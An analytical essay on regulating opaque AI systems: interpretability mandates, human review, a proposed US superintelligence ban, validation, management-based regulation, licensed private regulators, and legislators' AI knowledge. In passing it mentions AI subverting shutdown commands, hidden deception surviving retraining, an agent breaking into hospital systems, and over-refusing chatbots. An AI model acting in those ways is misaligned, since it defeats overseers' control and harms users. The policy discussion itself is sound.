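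One way to avoid the problem is to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, as Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Many developers instead keep the opaque model and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of its decisions. Rudin points out that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the developer could discard the model and use the explanation. If it matches in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader cannot tell which.

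Developers usually defend opaque models as more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires giving up interpretability, especially when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age or income. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. A rival model uses three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models made errors at similar rates. The longer COMPAS form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

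COMPAS doesn't fit an argument about opacity well, though. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. A court could order its disclosure, as one did with Idaho's benefits formula. Still, the comparison with a simpler model shows that 127 extra inputs can add no accuracy.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a general reason to expect such results. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and L* the lowest error that any available model achieves. The models that are nearly as good as the best are those for which

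L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. When luck plays a large part in the outcome, as it does in whether a borrower falls ill and stops paying, even the best model makes many errors and a great many others do about as well. A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. But a photograph either contains a chair or it doesn't. With so little luck involved, there may be no simple model among the good ones, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language.

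Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one forbids an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. To enforce it, a regulator must decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable model scored 0.8430 and the best opaque one 0.8440. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the interpretable model scored 0.900 and the opaque one 0.917, a difference the paper treats as a real loss. A tolerance of 0.005 would forbid the opaque model only in the first case, while a tolerance of 0.02 would forbid it in both. Averages can also hide which cases account for the loss. In a study of donated kidneys, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), simple rules lost almost nothing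 where they gave their most certain answers, and most of the loss came from less certain cases.

The regulator would also need a definition of "interpretable". Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, built models whose every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. These models performed as well as existing opaque models on 55 datasets. A bank using one could show an applicant which earlier borrowers counted most in the decision, but a neural network would still have determined which borrowers were similar. Decision trees are a standard example of interpretable models, but according to *No silver bullet*, the reasons a person reads off a tree may include many that made no difference to the result.

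A company could easily satisfy the strict rule by not looking very hard for an alternative. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that building an accurate interpretable model takes considerable subject knowledge, so a failed attempt may show only that the company's staff lacked that knowledge. Rudin's weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. A regulator could check that the company had filed the comparison, but the company would still have a reason to build a poor interpretable model. Rudin hopes the risk of public criticism would discourage this.

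The most serious objection is that some tasks have no adequate interpretable model. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or fix a program. Mangalam and Kiyono, who share Rudin's general view, consider a harder case in which both kinds of model exist. One predicts cardiac arrest from five measurements and catches 75% of cases. The other uses hundreds of variables in ways nobody can follow and catches 85%, so it would warn of 100 more arrests in every 1,000. They argue that such gaps often arise in hospitals because nobody has worked hard enough on the simpler model. But they accept an opaque model if serious attempts at an interpretable one have failed, the gain is substantial, and researchers have tested its behaviour thoroughly, for example by changing one measurement at a time.

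That concession is hard to avoid, because a flat ban on opaque models in medicine would sometimes lead to deaths. Rudin's strict rule avoids this problem because it applies only where an equally good alternative exists. It therefore would not cover chatbots or most scan readers, and a regulator would still have to decide what to do about them.

### Requiring a human decision

Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating deep learning systems by use, regardless of the model. For dangerous uses, such as medical devices or border control, the law would forbid a system from acting alone, however well it scored on benchmarks. A person would have to review each suggestion and take responsibility for the result. For uses with an acceptable risk, such as games and spam filters, the maker would only have to warn users, much as tobacco companies label cigarettes.

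A regulator could start on this without understanding how any network works, by sorting uses into the two groups and checking that a person makes the decisions in the first. Sorting is harder with a general chatbot, which may both summarise reports and give advice about chest pain. Checking is harder still, because a signature does not show whether the person thought about the case or just approved it. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research on how to keep reviewers engaged.

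Zhang's objection is strongest here, because evidence that a machine is unreliable does not show that adding a person improves the result. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve every verdict from a machine that reads scans. To know when to overrule the machine, the doctor needs some idea of which scans it gets wrong, but according to the argument against benchmarks, nobody can reliably predict this. The hospital could find out whether the doctor and machine together are safe by tracking patients' outcomes. But a regulator that trusts such evidence about the pair has little reason to reject the same kind of evidence about the machine alone.

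Human review can still be worth requiring, since it slows the spread of an error and gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. How practical it is depends on the task. A doctor can take another minute over a scan, but a car that needs a passenger to approve every turn is no longer driverless. Stanovsky and colleagues list autonomous vehicles as a possible high-risk use, so their rule could take driverless taxis off the road even if records showed they crashed less often than human drivers.

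### Forbidding what nobody can show to be safe

Human review offers little protection against a system that can outwit its reviewers, so some safety advocates conclude that nobody should build one. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His argument is partly about opacity. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from his office, he complains that the heads of the big AI companies admit to not fully understanding their own products and to losing control of them.

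The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

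The threshold is the easiest part to enforce, because an inspector can work out the number of operations from records of how many processors a company ran and for how long. Enforcing the permanent ban takes much more judgement. The office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, this could cover chatbots already on sale. The definition also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The department would have to test a model to find out whether it has that capability, and the test could miss it just because the testers used the wrong wording.

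The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Its inspectors would have to confirm that a capability was gone, which they cannot do with any current method of looking inside a large model.

The summary does not make explanation a condition for ending the pause. Officials who relied on trials or benchmarks to end it would be approving systems that were still opaque. If they instead agreed with Stanovsky and colleagues, they would have no test they could trust, and the pause could continue until interpretability research made a breakthrough.

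The comparison with drugs is a weak argument against a ban on superintelligence. A drug company can limit a trial to a few thousand volunteers, but a system able to overpower humanity might not stay within its trial. The double-standard objection is also weak, because no human official now does the job that such a system would do. Zhang's broader complaint, that reformers treat their proposals as having no downsides, applies more to the pause. Zhang cites a Chinese rule on generative AI that in effect requires zero risk, and so leads companies to build chatbots that refuse too much. The American pause would hold back useful systems along with dangerous ones, and whether that is justified depends on how likely and how bad the disaster is.

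Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and reports the common objection that sweeping restrictions would slow the United States while China carried on. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors under an AI treaty might be able to count processors, as inspectors under the nuclear treaty counted missiles, but they would have no comparable way to establish what a trained model can do.

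## The case that rules can work without explanation

An agency that cannot explain a trained model can still count the model's mistakes, inspect how its maker looks for faults, or license specialists to do the supervising. Scholars have proposed each of these as a way to regulate opaque systems without waiting for interpretability research. Each proposal must address the claim by Stanovsky and colleagues that nobody knows how far to trust a test result outside the test.

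### Judging a system by its results

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators put too much weight on explanation and too little on validation, which means checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. One of their reasons is that a person who receives a plausible explanation for a recommendation may stop checking whether the recommendation is right, which some researchers call the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI). A doctor might therefore catch more errors with no explanation than with a bad one.

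They sort systems by whether the outputs are valid and whether anyone can explain them:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A linear formula for managing a warehouse's stock. Firms can use it freely. | A well-tested deep network for diagnosis. Hospitals can use it if testing continues and the developer is liable for harm. |
| Not shown to be valid | A readable model with too little testing behind it. It belongs in supervised trials. | A credit scorer built on incomplete or biased data. Regulators should keep it off the market, and may need to ban it. |

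Under this scheme, a hospital could buy a tested diagnostic network even if nobody can explain it, but would have to wait for a readable formula to be tested before buying it. Idaho's benefits formula was unreliable even though people could read it once the state released it.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would require AI systems to be validated before and after release, with independent bodies evaluating the high-risk ones. Governments would pay for shared datasets and computing power so that small companies could afford the tests. Strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, would give them a reason to test thoroughly. Developers would still have to explain their systems where they could do so at reasonable cost. Much of this is familiar to American banks, which already work under Federal Reserve guidance on validating their models.

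A drawback of the scheme is that nobody can tell a valid opaque system from an invalid one by looking at it. A system can also become valid or invalid without changing. For the X-ray model that relied on chest drains, validity depended on which patients were being X-rayed.

Testing after release is the best answer to this. Suppose a regulator allows a scan reader to miss at most 5% of collapsed lungs, and the system misses 4% in trials. At a new hospital with different scanners, it misses 12%. If the hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs a month, the misses rise from about four to about twelve. Once doctors have found the missed cases by other means, a month's records would probably be enough to reveal the problem, and the hospital could switch the system off without knowing why it was failing. Stanovsky and colleagues' argument is about approval before release, which requires predicting how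 the system will perform. Monitoring doesn't require that prediction, but it detects the problem late, in this case after about eight additional missed diagnoses.

Some failures are much harder to detect from results, and some may never be detected. The hospital learns about a missed collapsed lung because the patient gets worse, but the bank never learns that a refused applicant would have repaid unless a regulator makes it lend to a few refused applicants at random. Rare failures take many results to detect, and an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may do all its damage the first time. The record also becomes much less useful whenever a company replaces the model behind its product. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel acknowledge part of the difficulty and leave to future research how far anyone can assess validity in systems that keep changing.

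### Making firms look for their own failures

Someone also has to decide which results to monitor, which is easy for a system that reads scans and very hard for a chatbot that people use for homework, legal advice and company. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think the regulator should make firms do most of this work. Coglianese helped define management-based regulation more than twenty years ago, and Crum is a computer scientist.

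Sceptics argue that any rule is a generalisation, which works when the things it covers are alike, change little and go wrong for reasons people understand. AI systems do jobs as different as recommending films, detecting cancer and driving cars. Even two systems with the same job may differ in their design, data and training, and a change in any of these can greatly alter the results. Their failures have many causes. By the time a rule takes effect, the firm may have retrained the system or its customers may have found a new use for it.

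A fixed rule can even make discrimination harder to notice. Coglianese and Crum consider a ban on using race as a variable. A bank's lending model could still discriminate, because postcodes carry some of the same information. If the ban also kept the bank from comparing its decisions by race, the bank would be less likely to notice. Coglianese and Crum call such rules guardrails and prefer a leash, which lets a dog explore but requires someone to hold the other end.

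A firm would have to follow what managers call the "plan-do-check-act" cycle. A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 helps show what this involves. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark street 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but failed to determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone.

At the planning stage, the firm writes down what the car is for and how it could hurt someone, which ought to include hitting pedestrians at night. It then trains the car under procedures meant to reduce those risks. It may have to hire people to provoke mistakes, a practice called red-teaming, and teach its supervisors to stay alert. Once the car is on the road, the firm keeps checking it through monitoring, audits and channels for reporting trouble, like the anonymous one that the Federal Aviation Administration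 (FAA) provides for people who see a pilot behaving dangerously. Finally, the firm changes the car or the procedures based on what it has learned, records the change and starts again. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The reviewer could have done so without knowing why the network would fail to recognise the woman.

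The regulator would demand more where the danger is greater. A film recommender is unlikely to do anything worse than lose subscribers, but a pizza-delivery robot can cause a road accident. If a firm's earlier system had leaked private data, the regulator might require more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the plan.

Coglianese and Crum would keep some fixed rules. A braking system that uses AI should have to pass the same performance test as any other braking system, because it has one well-defined job and the test measures how well it does that job. A law might also require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with crisis line details. But no set of tests covers all the uses of a general-purpose model. For harms that are hard to specify, Coglianese and Crum think management-based regulation may often be the only practical option.

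Other industries provide some evidence that rules can work without explanation. In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals without telling them what to do or how much to cut. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found in data on just over 31,000 plants that releases fell further at plants under these laws than at others. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cite an earlier presentation of Bennear's research that put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. Weight is a crude measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others.

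The evidence on food is closer to what a regulator would want, because it measures illness. American juice makers have to identify and control the points in their process where contamination could occur. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, a benefit that compared well with the cost.

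A similar rule for seafood seems to have done less. The Mercatus Center, a research centre sceptical of regulation, reports in *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* that illnesses from oysters had virtually doubled by 2011 despite the rule, though they might have risen even more without it. The suggested reason for the difference is that a juice maker that finds germs can heat the juice, while a firm selling oysters to be eaten raw has no stage at which to remove contamination. AI companies could be in either position. A company that discovers its chatbot giving self-harm instructions can filter those requests. If it discovers a tendency to deceive, it can retrain the model, but may be unable to tell whether the tendency has gone or only become harder to find. A good plan would then require it to hold the product back.

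It may not do so, because firms can write excellent plans and change nothing. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may simply "go through the motions". Coglianese and Nash reviewed four studies of management-based programmes and found effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. In one voluntary programme, about 300 metal-finishing firms reported lower environmental impacts than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme started in 1998.

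Profit partly explains this, because a firm with a duty to plan looks for improvements and then tends to carry out those that also make it money. Coglianese and Nash summarise discussions in which many experts thought the largest environmental gains required heavy investment, and doubted that planning alone would produce it. By the same reasoning, an AI company would correct an embarrassing and easily fixed fault that its planning revealed, but a duty to plan would not be enough to make it delay a profitable model by six months, even if the planning revealed a reason to.

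Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies were unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main means of environmental protection. Coglianese now wants to give them the leading role in regulating AI. The two views are compatible, because environmental agencies could also set emissions limits and require particular equipment, and Coglianese and Crum think regulators of AI can seldom do the equivalent. Their case for using these strategies in AI therefore depends more on the lack of alternatives than on the strategies' record in other fields.

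Their remedy for empty paperwork is auditing, by the regulator or an outside firm. An auditor can detect some pretence without understanding a model's weights, for example by repeating a few of the company's tests or comparing users' complaints with the risks in the plan. If the plan lists forty risks and the company has changed nothing because of them, the auditor should ask why. Judging whether the remaining risks are small enough is harder, and a management-based rule often leaves that to the company.

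### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, think the public should make that judgement. They point out that under Canadian safety rules a soft toy fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written a comparable definition of a "fair" or "robust" AI system. Governments lack the expertise, and industry has more expertise but no mandate to decide how much unfairness or danger everyone else should accept. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that governments choose the results they want and private regulators work out how to achieve them. They first published the idea in 2019. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would supervise.

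With driverless cars, for example, the government might first set a maximum accident rate. Companies that wanted to act as regulators would apply for a licence and show that their methods could keep cars within the limit. Every maker of driverless cars would have to hire a licensed regulator and pay its fees. The regulator might demand data from the cars, use its own machine learning to search the data for risky driving, and order changes. It could also impose fines if the government authorised it to. A carmaker that found its regulator slow or expensive could switch to another. The government would track accidents, and if the cars under one regulator crashed too often, it could suspend or revoke that regulator's licence.

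The fees are meant to attract investors and engineers to the business of checking AI. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research concerned safety, and they think public agencies are poorly suited to inventing new technology. The government would have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. It would still need its own experts, and taxpayers would still fund its oversight.

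Carmakers may want to hire whichever regulator asks the least of them. Hadfield and Clark argue that the threat of losing their licences would stop private regulators from competing on leniency, and that they would compete on cost and efficiency instead. Suppose the limit is two injury accidents per million miles, or 200 per 100 million. Over 100 million miles, cars under a strict regulator have 150 such accidents and cars under a lenient one have 260. The lenient regulator should lose its licence because its cars exceeded the limit. The strict regulator has good reason to point this out, because it has lost customers to the lenient one.

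This works because car accidents are common enough to count. In Hadfield and Clark's most developed example, private regulators test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. In most years there would probably be no attack, even if the regulator were careless. They propose that a panel of experts should instead license a testing company if its work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not make such attacks easier. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence and might develop more specific measures as it learned. That may be the best anyone can do, but the panel would be judging how companies test opaque models, not outcomes. It would need much of the knowledge that governments lack, and that lack was a main reason for proposing a market.

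Hadfield and Clark give two historical warnings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, credit-rating agencies had legal protection against liability for mistaken ratings and no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had far too little money to supervise the work. A market in regulation would not help a government that was unwilling to regulate. It also needs enough customers to support several competing regulators, and only a few companies make the most advanced models. Many of the people qualified to check those models would come from the same companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes a variant of the scheme, suggests capping the share of staff with industry experience and keeping recent industry employees off the regulators'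 boards.

In 2026 American legislators took up parts of the idea, under the name "independent verification organizations". Virginia ordered a study of the model in April, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for it. Connecticut's legislature followed with a voluntary pilot, and in September California's governor signed a law on how such organisations can assess AI systems, CIO Dive reported. A federal discussion draft goes further. It would require the government to license verifiers, which the developers of large frontier models would then hire, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A verifier that found a violation would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could go to court, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Because each developer would hire its own verifier, the government would have to watch for leniency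 here too.

### Deciding what is acceptable

A private regulator can keep accidents below a limit only after someone has set it. The other two proposals also leave a limit unset. A regulator must decide how many missed diagnoses to tolerate before calling a scan reader valid, and an auditor needs some idea of how much risk may remain before saying that a company has controlled it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would allow lawmakers to wait for more data before setting targets, such as a maximum number of incidents that cause injury or damage. Until then, the private regulators or the companies would in effect decide how much harm to accept.

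Coglianese and Crum suggest comparing an AI system's mistakes with those of the people who do the job now. This gives a regulator a starting point, but the regulator must still decide whether a driverless car should be as safe as the average driver, as safe as a good one, or much safer than either.

Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit discourages the excessive caution that Zhang complained of. An inspector can check both figures without understanding the model, but someone first has to decide which questions the chatbot should refuse. That decision is partly political, because Chinese regulation also requires generative AI services to adhere to "core socialist values".

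Democracies would still have to make political choices about a model they understood completely. Suppose two districts each send a bank 100 loan applicants, of whom 80 in the first and 60 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve those 140 people and nobody else. The second district's approval rate would be 75% of the first's, which would fail the four-fifths rule that American auditors apply to hiring. To pass, the bank could refuse five people in the first district who would have repaid, or approve four in the second who would not. A legislature could order either change or decide that 75% is acceptable, and an explanation of the model would not settle which it should choose.

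## What legislators know, and whether knowing more changes what they do

Most surveys of legislators ask whether they use AI or how well they think they understand it. Neither answer shows whether they know why AI systems fail. A senator who has never used a chatbot but has read a careful investigation of a fatal crash may know more about such failures than a colleague who uses chatbots every day.

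### Use and self-assessment

In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and colleagues that they had rarely or never used AI. They included the chairs of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer". Other members use AI constantly, and age does not neatly separate the two groups. Representative Bobby Scott, who is 79, uses it every day, while Mike Johnson, the 54-year-old Speaker of the House, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

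Two dozen interviews cannot show what share of Congress uses AI, and the answer depends on what counts as using it. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse doubted that he used AI but mentioned the automatic summaries in Google's search results. Spam filters are learned systems too, so almost anyone with an email account uses AI. Senators who want to try the latest systems may be unable to do so at work. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about regulation.

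Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes an anonymous poll of state legislators from March 2026. Most of the 40 who responded said they used AI in their work. When asked who should regulate it, 73% of the Democrats and 28% of the Republicans chose the federal government, and 40% of the Republicans chose the states. The percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% was probably 11 people. The six questions covered use and policy, so the poll cannot show whether legislators who used AI understood it better than those who didn't.

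Legislators rate their own understanding of AI modestly. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that only 23% of the 108 British MPs YouGov surveyed in May 2023 felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. According to Verdict, 69% of the MPs lacked confidence in the ability of existing regulators to govern AI. In the same year, Fox News asked members of Congress to rate their knowledge of AI from one to ten. Representative Don Bacon, who had read a couple of books about AI, gave himself a five, Raasch reported. Such ratings are hard to compare, because legislators who have read about AI may be more aware of what they don't know and rate themselves lower than colleagues who have read nothing.

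Academic work also leaves legislators' understanding of AI untested. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 American state legislators to take a survey in December 2021. Only 129 offices (about 2%) responded, and staff could answer for their employer. The researchers asked how much respondents had heard about AI and what they wanted done about it. Of those who responded, 65% preferred to start regulating rather than wait, and 96% wanted AI managed carefully. No question had a right answer, so the results don't show whether respondents knew what needed managing.

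After ControlAI briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez judged that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. This is an advocacy group's impression of its own meetings, and ControlAI has an interest in finding that politicians need briefing. The remarks García Martínez recorded are more useful than the percentage. One parliamentarian said that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, a belief that leaves little reason to support outside inspection.

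### What legislators say about causes

The closest thing to a test of whether legislators understand why AI systems fail is a study of what some of them said in public. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analysed two hearings from autumn 2021, one on bias and one on data, in which 24 members of the European Parliament's special committee on AI questioned experts.

Several members described causes well. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques pointed out that unrepresentative data can make a system biased, but that representative data can also lead it to reproduce a society's racism and sexism. Pilar del Castillo Vera said that a rigorously tested system might still produce biased results in the real world, which can happen because of distribution shift. Elena Kountoura said that opacity made bias hard to detect. Others made weaker claims. Kosma Złotowski doubted that a decision based on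 objective, well-structured data could be discriminatory, and Adriana Maldonado López was confident that AI systems could correct their own biases.

Chiappetta concludes that the members' understanding was limited and that some thought AI was sentient. The main quotation supporting the second point is from Gilles Lebreton, who asked whether AI had evolved so far that it was "capable of creating its own selection criteria". His question fairly describes machine learning, in which training produces the criteria, and does not mention consciousness. Chiappetta describes algorithms as rules that people create, which fits programmed software better, and so may have treated a correct insight as a mistake. Testing the members' understanding properly would require answers that specialists had agreed on in advance.

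Hearings are also a poor measure of what members know, because members choose what to ask, and Chiappetta acknowledges that their parties influence the choice. A member may ask a naive question to get an expert's answer on the record. These members had joined a committee devoted to AI, so they probably knew more about it than most of their colleagues.

In ZHAW's *How much do Swiss politicians know about Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Ricardo Chavarriaga, a researcher who advises politicians, gave his impression that they, like the public, tended to mistake systems that do one task well for something close to general human intelligence, and to overestimate how thoroughly developers had tested them. This resembles Raji and colleagues' complaint that lawmakers assume AI products work. Chavarriaga thought the biggest misperception might be that AI experts fully understand how their systems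 behave once people start using them.

Few people have tried to teach legislators why AI systems fail and then checked whether it worked. Hopsø and Svanæs, in *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, found no earlier literature on educating lawmakers about AI. They built a three-hour workshop in Norway, but evaluated it only by observing and interviewing three participants aged 15 to 17. In one exercise, participants predict a house's price by stretching a piece of string through pins that mark the sizes and prices of other houses. In another, they rate job applicants using data about a company's current employees and discuss the bias that results. One participant said that people on his side of politics often dismissed such bias, and that the workshop had helped explain why it could occur, which is what a legislator would need to understand.

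### Sending legislators information

Experiments show more clearly whether information affects what legislators do. The main one on AI is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the country.

Each office received one of six emails at random, which combined two ways of presenting AI, as a matter of international competition or of ethics, with three kinds of content. Some offices got a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Some got expert information with a fact sheet. The rest, the control group, got only background on the think tank. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff counted link clicks, webinar registrations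 and attendance.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, 13 or 14 in every 100 would have engaged after receiving a story. Schiff and Schiff regard the two as equally effective. The ethical and competitive versions also did equally well. Schiff and Schiff report that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded much more, although the others probably needed the information more.

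Random assignment supports the conclusion that the emails caused the extra engagement. But a click shows only that someone, perhaps an aide, was curious. Schiff and Schiff did not test what anyone learned or track how anyone voted. A reader of the Williams story could have blamed the software's training data, a poor photograph or officers who trusted a match without checking it, and each would suggest a different law.

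Similar experiments on drug addiction support this caution. Researchers sent thousands of legislators a fact sheet, with or without a personal story in the accompanying email. According to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, the first two trials found that stories about the sender's own experience or motives made legislators more likely to click on the fact sheet. Legislators had not yet opened the fact sheet when they chose to click, so its contents could not explain the difference.

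*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether briefings change legislators' positions on real bills. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four of the bills, chosen at random. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), presents staff briefings and cues from colleagues as two of the things that help legislators take positions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Zelizer said that legislators follow the best-informed members, so when those members change their minds, others do too.

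If the same is true of AI, teaching a few members could be enough. Rutgers (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with scientific training often serve as trusted sources for their colleagues. Congress has a few such members, including Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, who went back to university to study machine learning. But the bills in Zelizer's study were not about AI, and a legislator can change position after a briefing without understanding the subject any better.

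New facts do not always change how legislators talk. A study of European Parliament debates, summarised by the German research centre CAIS, found that members told largely the same stories about AI after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as before it. Yet in 2023 the Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of models like ChatGPT to its draft of the AI Act. Speeches may therefore be a poor guide to whether legislators have learned something.

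### Persuasion by briefing

ControlAI's briefings have had far more visible results than a rise in clicks. García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers the group met agreed to support its campaign publicly. In a later assessment, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 supporters by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who had not backed the campaign before a meeting signed. The assessors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

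These figures show that ControlAI is good at persuading people. Its supporters sign a statement that prominent scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, that superintelligent AI would endanger national security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. The statement does not cover how AI systems learn or why they fail, so a member could sincerely sign it while believing that engineers would program a superintelligence line by line.

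The briefings also rely heavily on authority. García Martínez advises starting with the names of Nobel laureates and company heads who have called for action, because a campaigner alone is not credible enough. The pitch should also avoid technical detail so that politicians can remember and repeat the argument. It does explain that AI is "grown, not built", so some members may have learned something important, but ControlAI measured their support and did not test their understanding.

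If an industry lobbyist used the same techniques on similar politicians and persuaded half of them to oppose the same regulation, the lobbyist's success rate would match ControlAI's. The two campaigns could not both be right, but we could not tell from their success rates which group of politicians understood the subject.

It is also unclear how much of the support came from the briefings. ControlAI had no control group, and politicians who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI may already be worried about them. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could reflect a better pitch, more alarming news or a difference in how the campaign counted.

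The campaign has nevertheless led to legislative proposals. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted an amendment to a cyber security bill with the group's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The MPs could propose this power without knowing what might make it necessary, because the amendment would also require the minister to report on the causes and potential causes of such emergencies.

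### Who advises legislators

Many legislators would say that only their advisers need to understand AI. James Clyburn, an 86-year-old congressman from South Carolina, told an interviewer in 2026 that he had learned only about a week earlier what ChatGPT was, but that he had "a great staff". The National's *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians* (2026) defends him by arguing that lawmakers have passed many laws about dairy farming without knowing much about cows.

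The staff may not know much either. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional aides who are told only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. The demand for advice is growing. Legislators in 48 American states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the time Transformer reported on the subject.

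Fellowships bring some specialists into Congress. Wagstaff, a machine learning scientist who had worked on NASA's Mars rovers, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (Wagstaff, 2026). Other schemes place technologists in congressional offices or train existing staff. Critics say too many of these schemes have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the schemes do good, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

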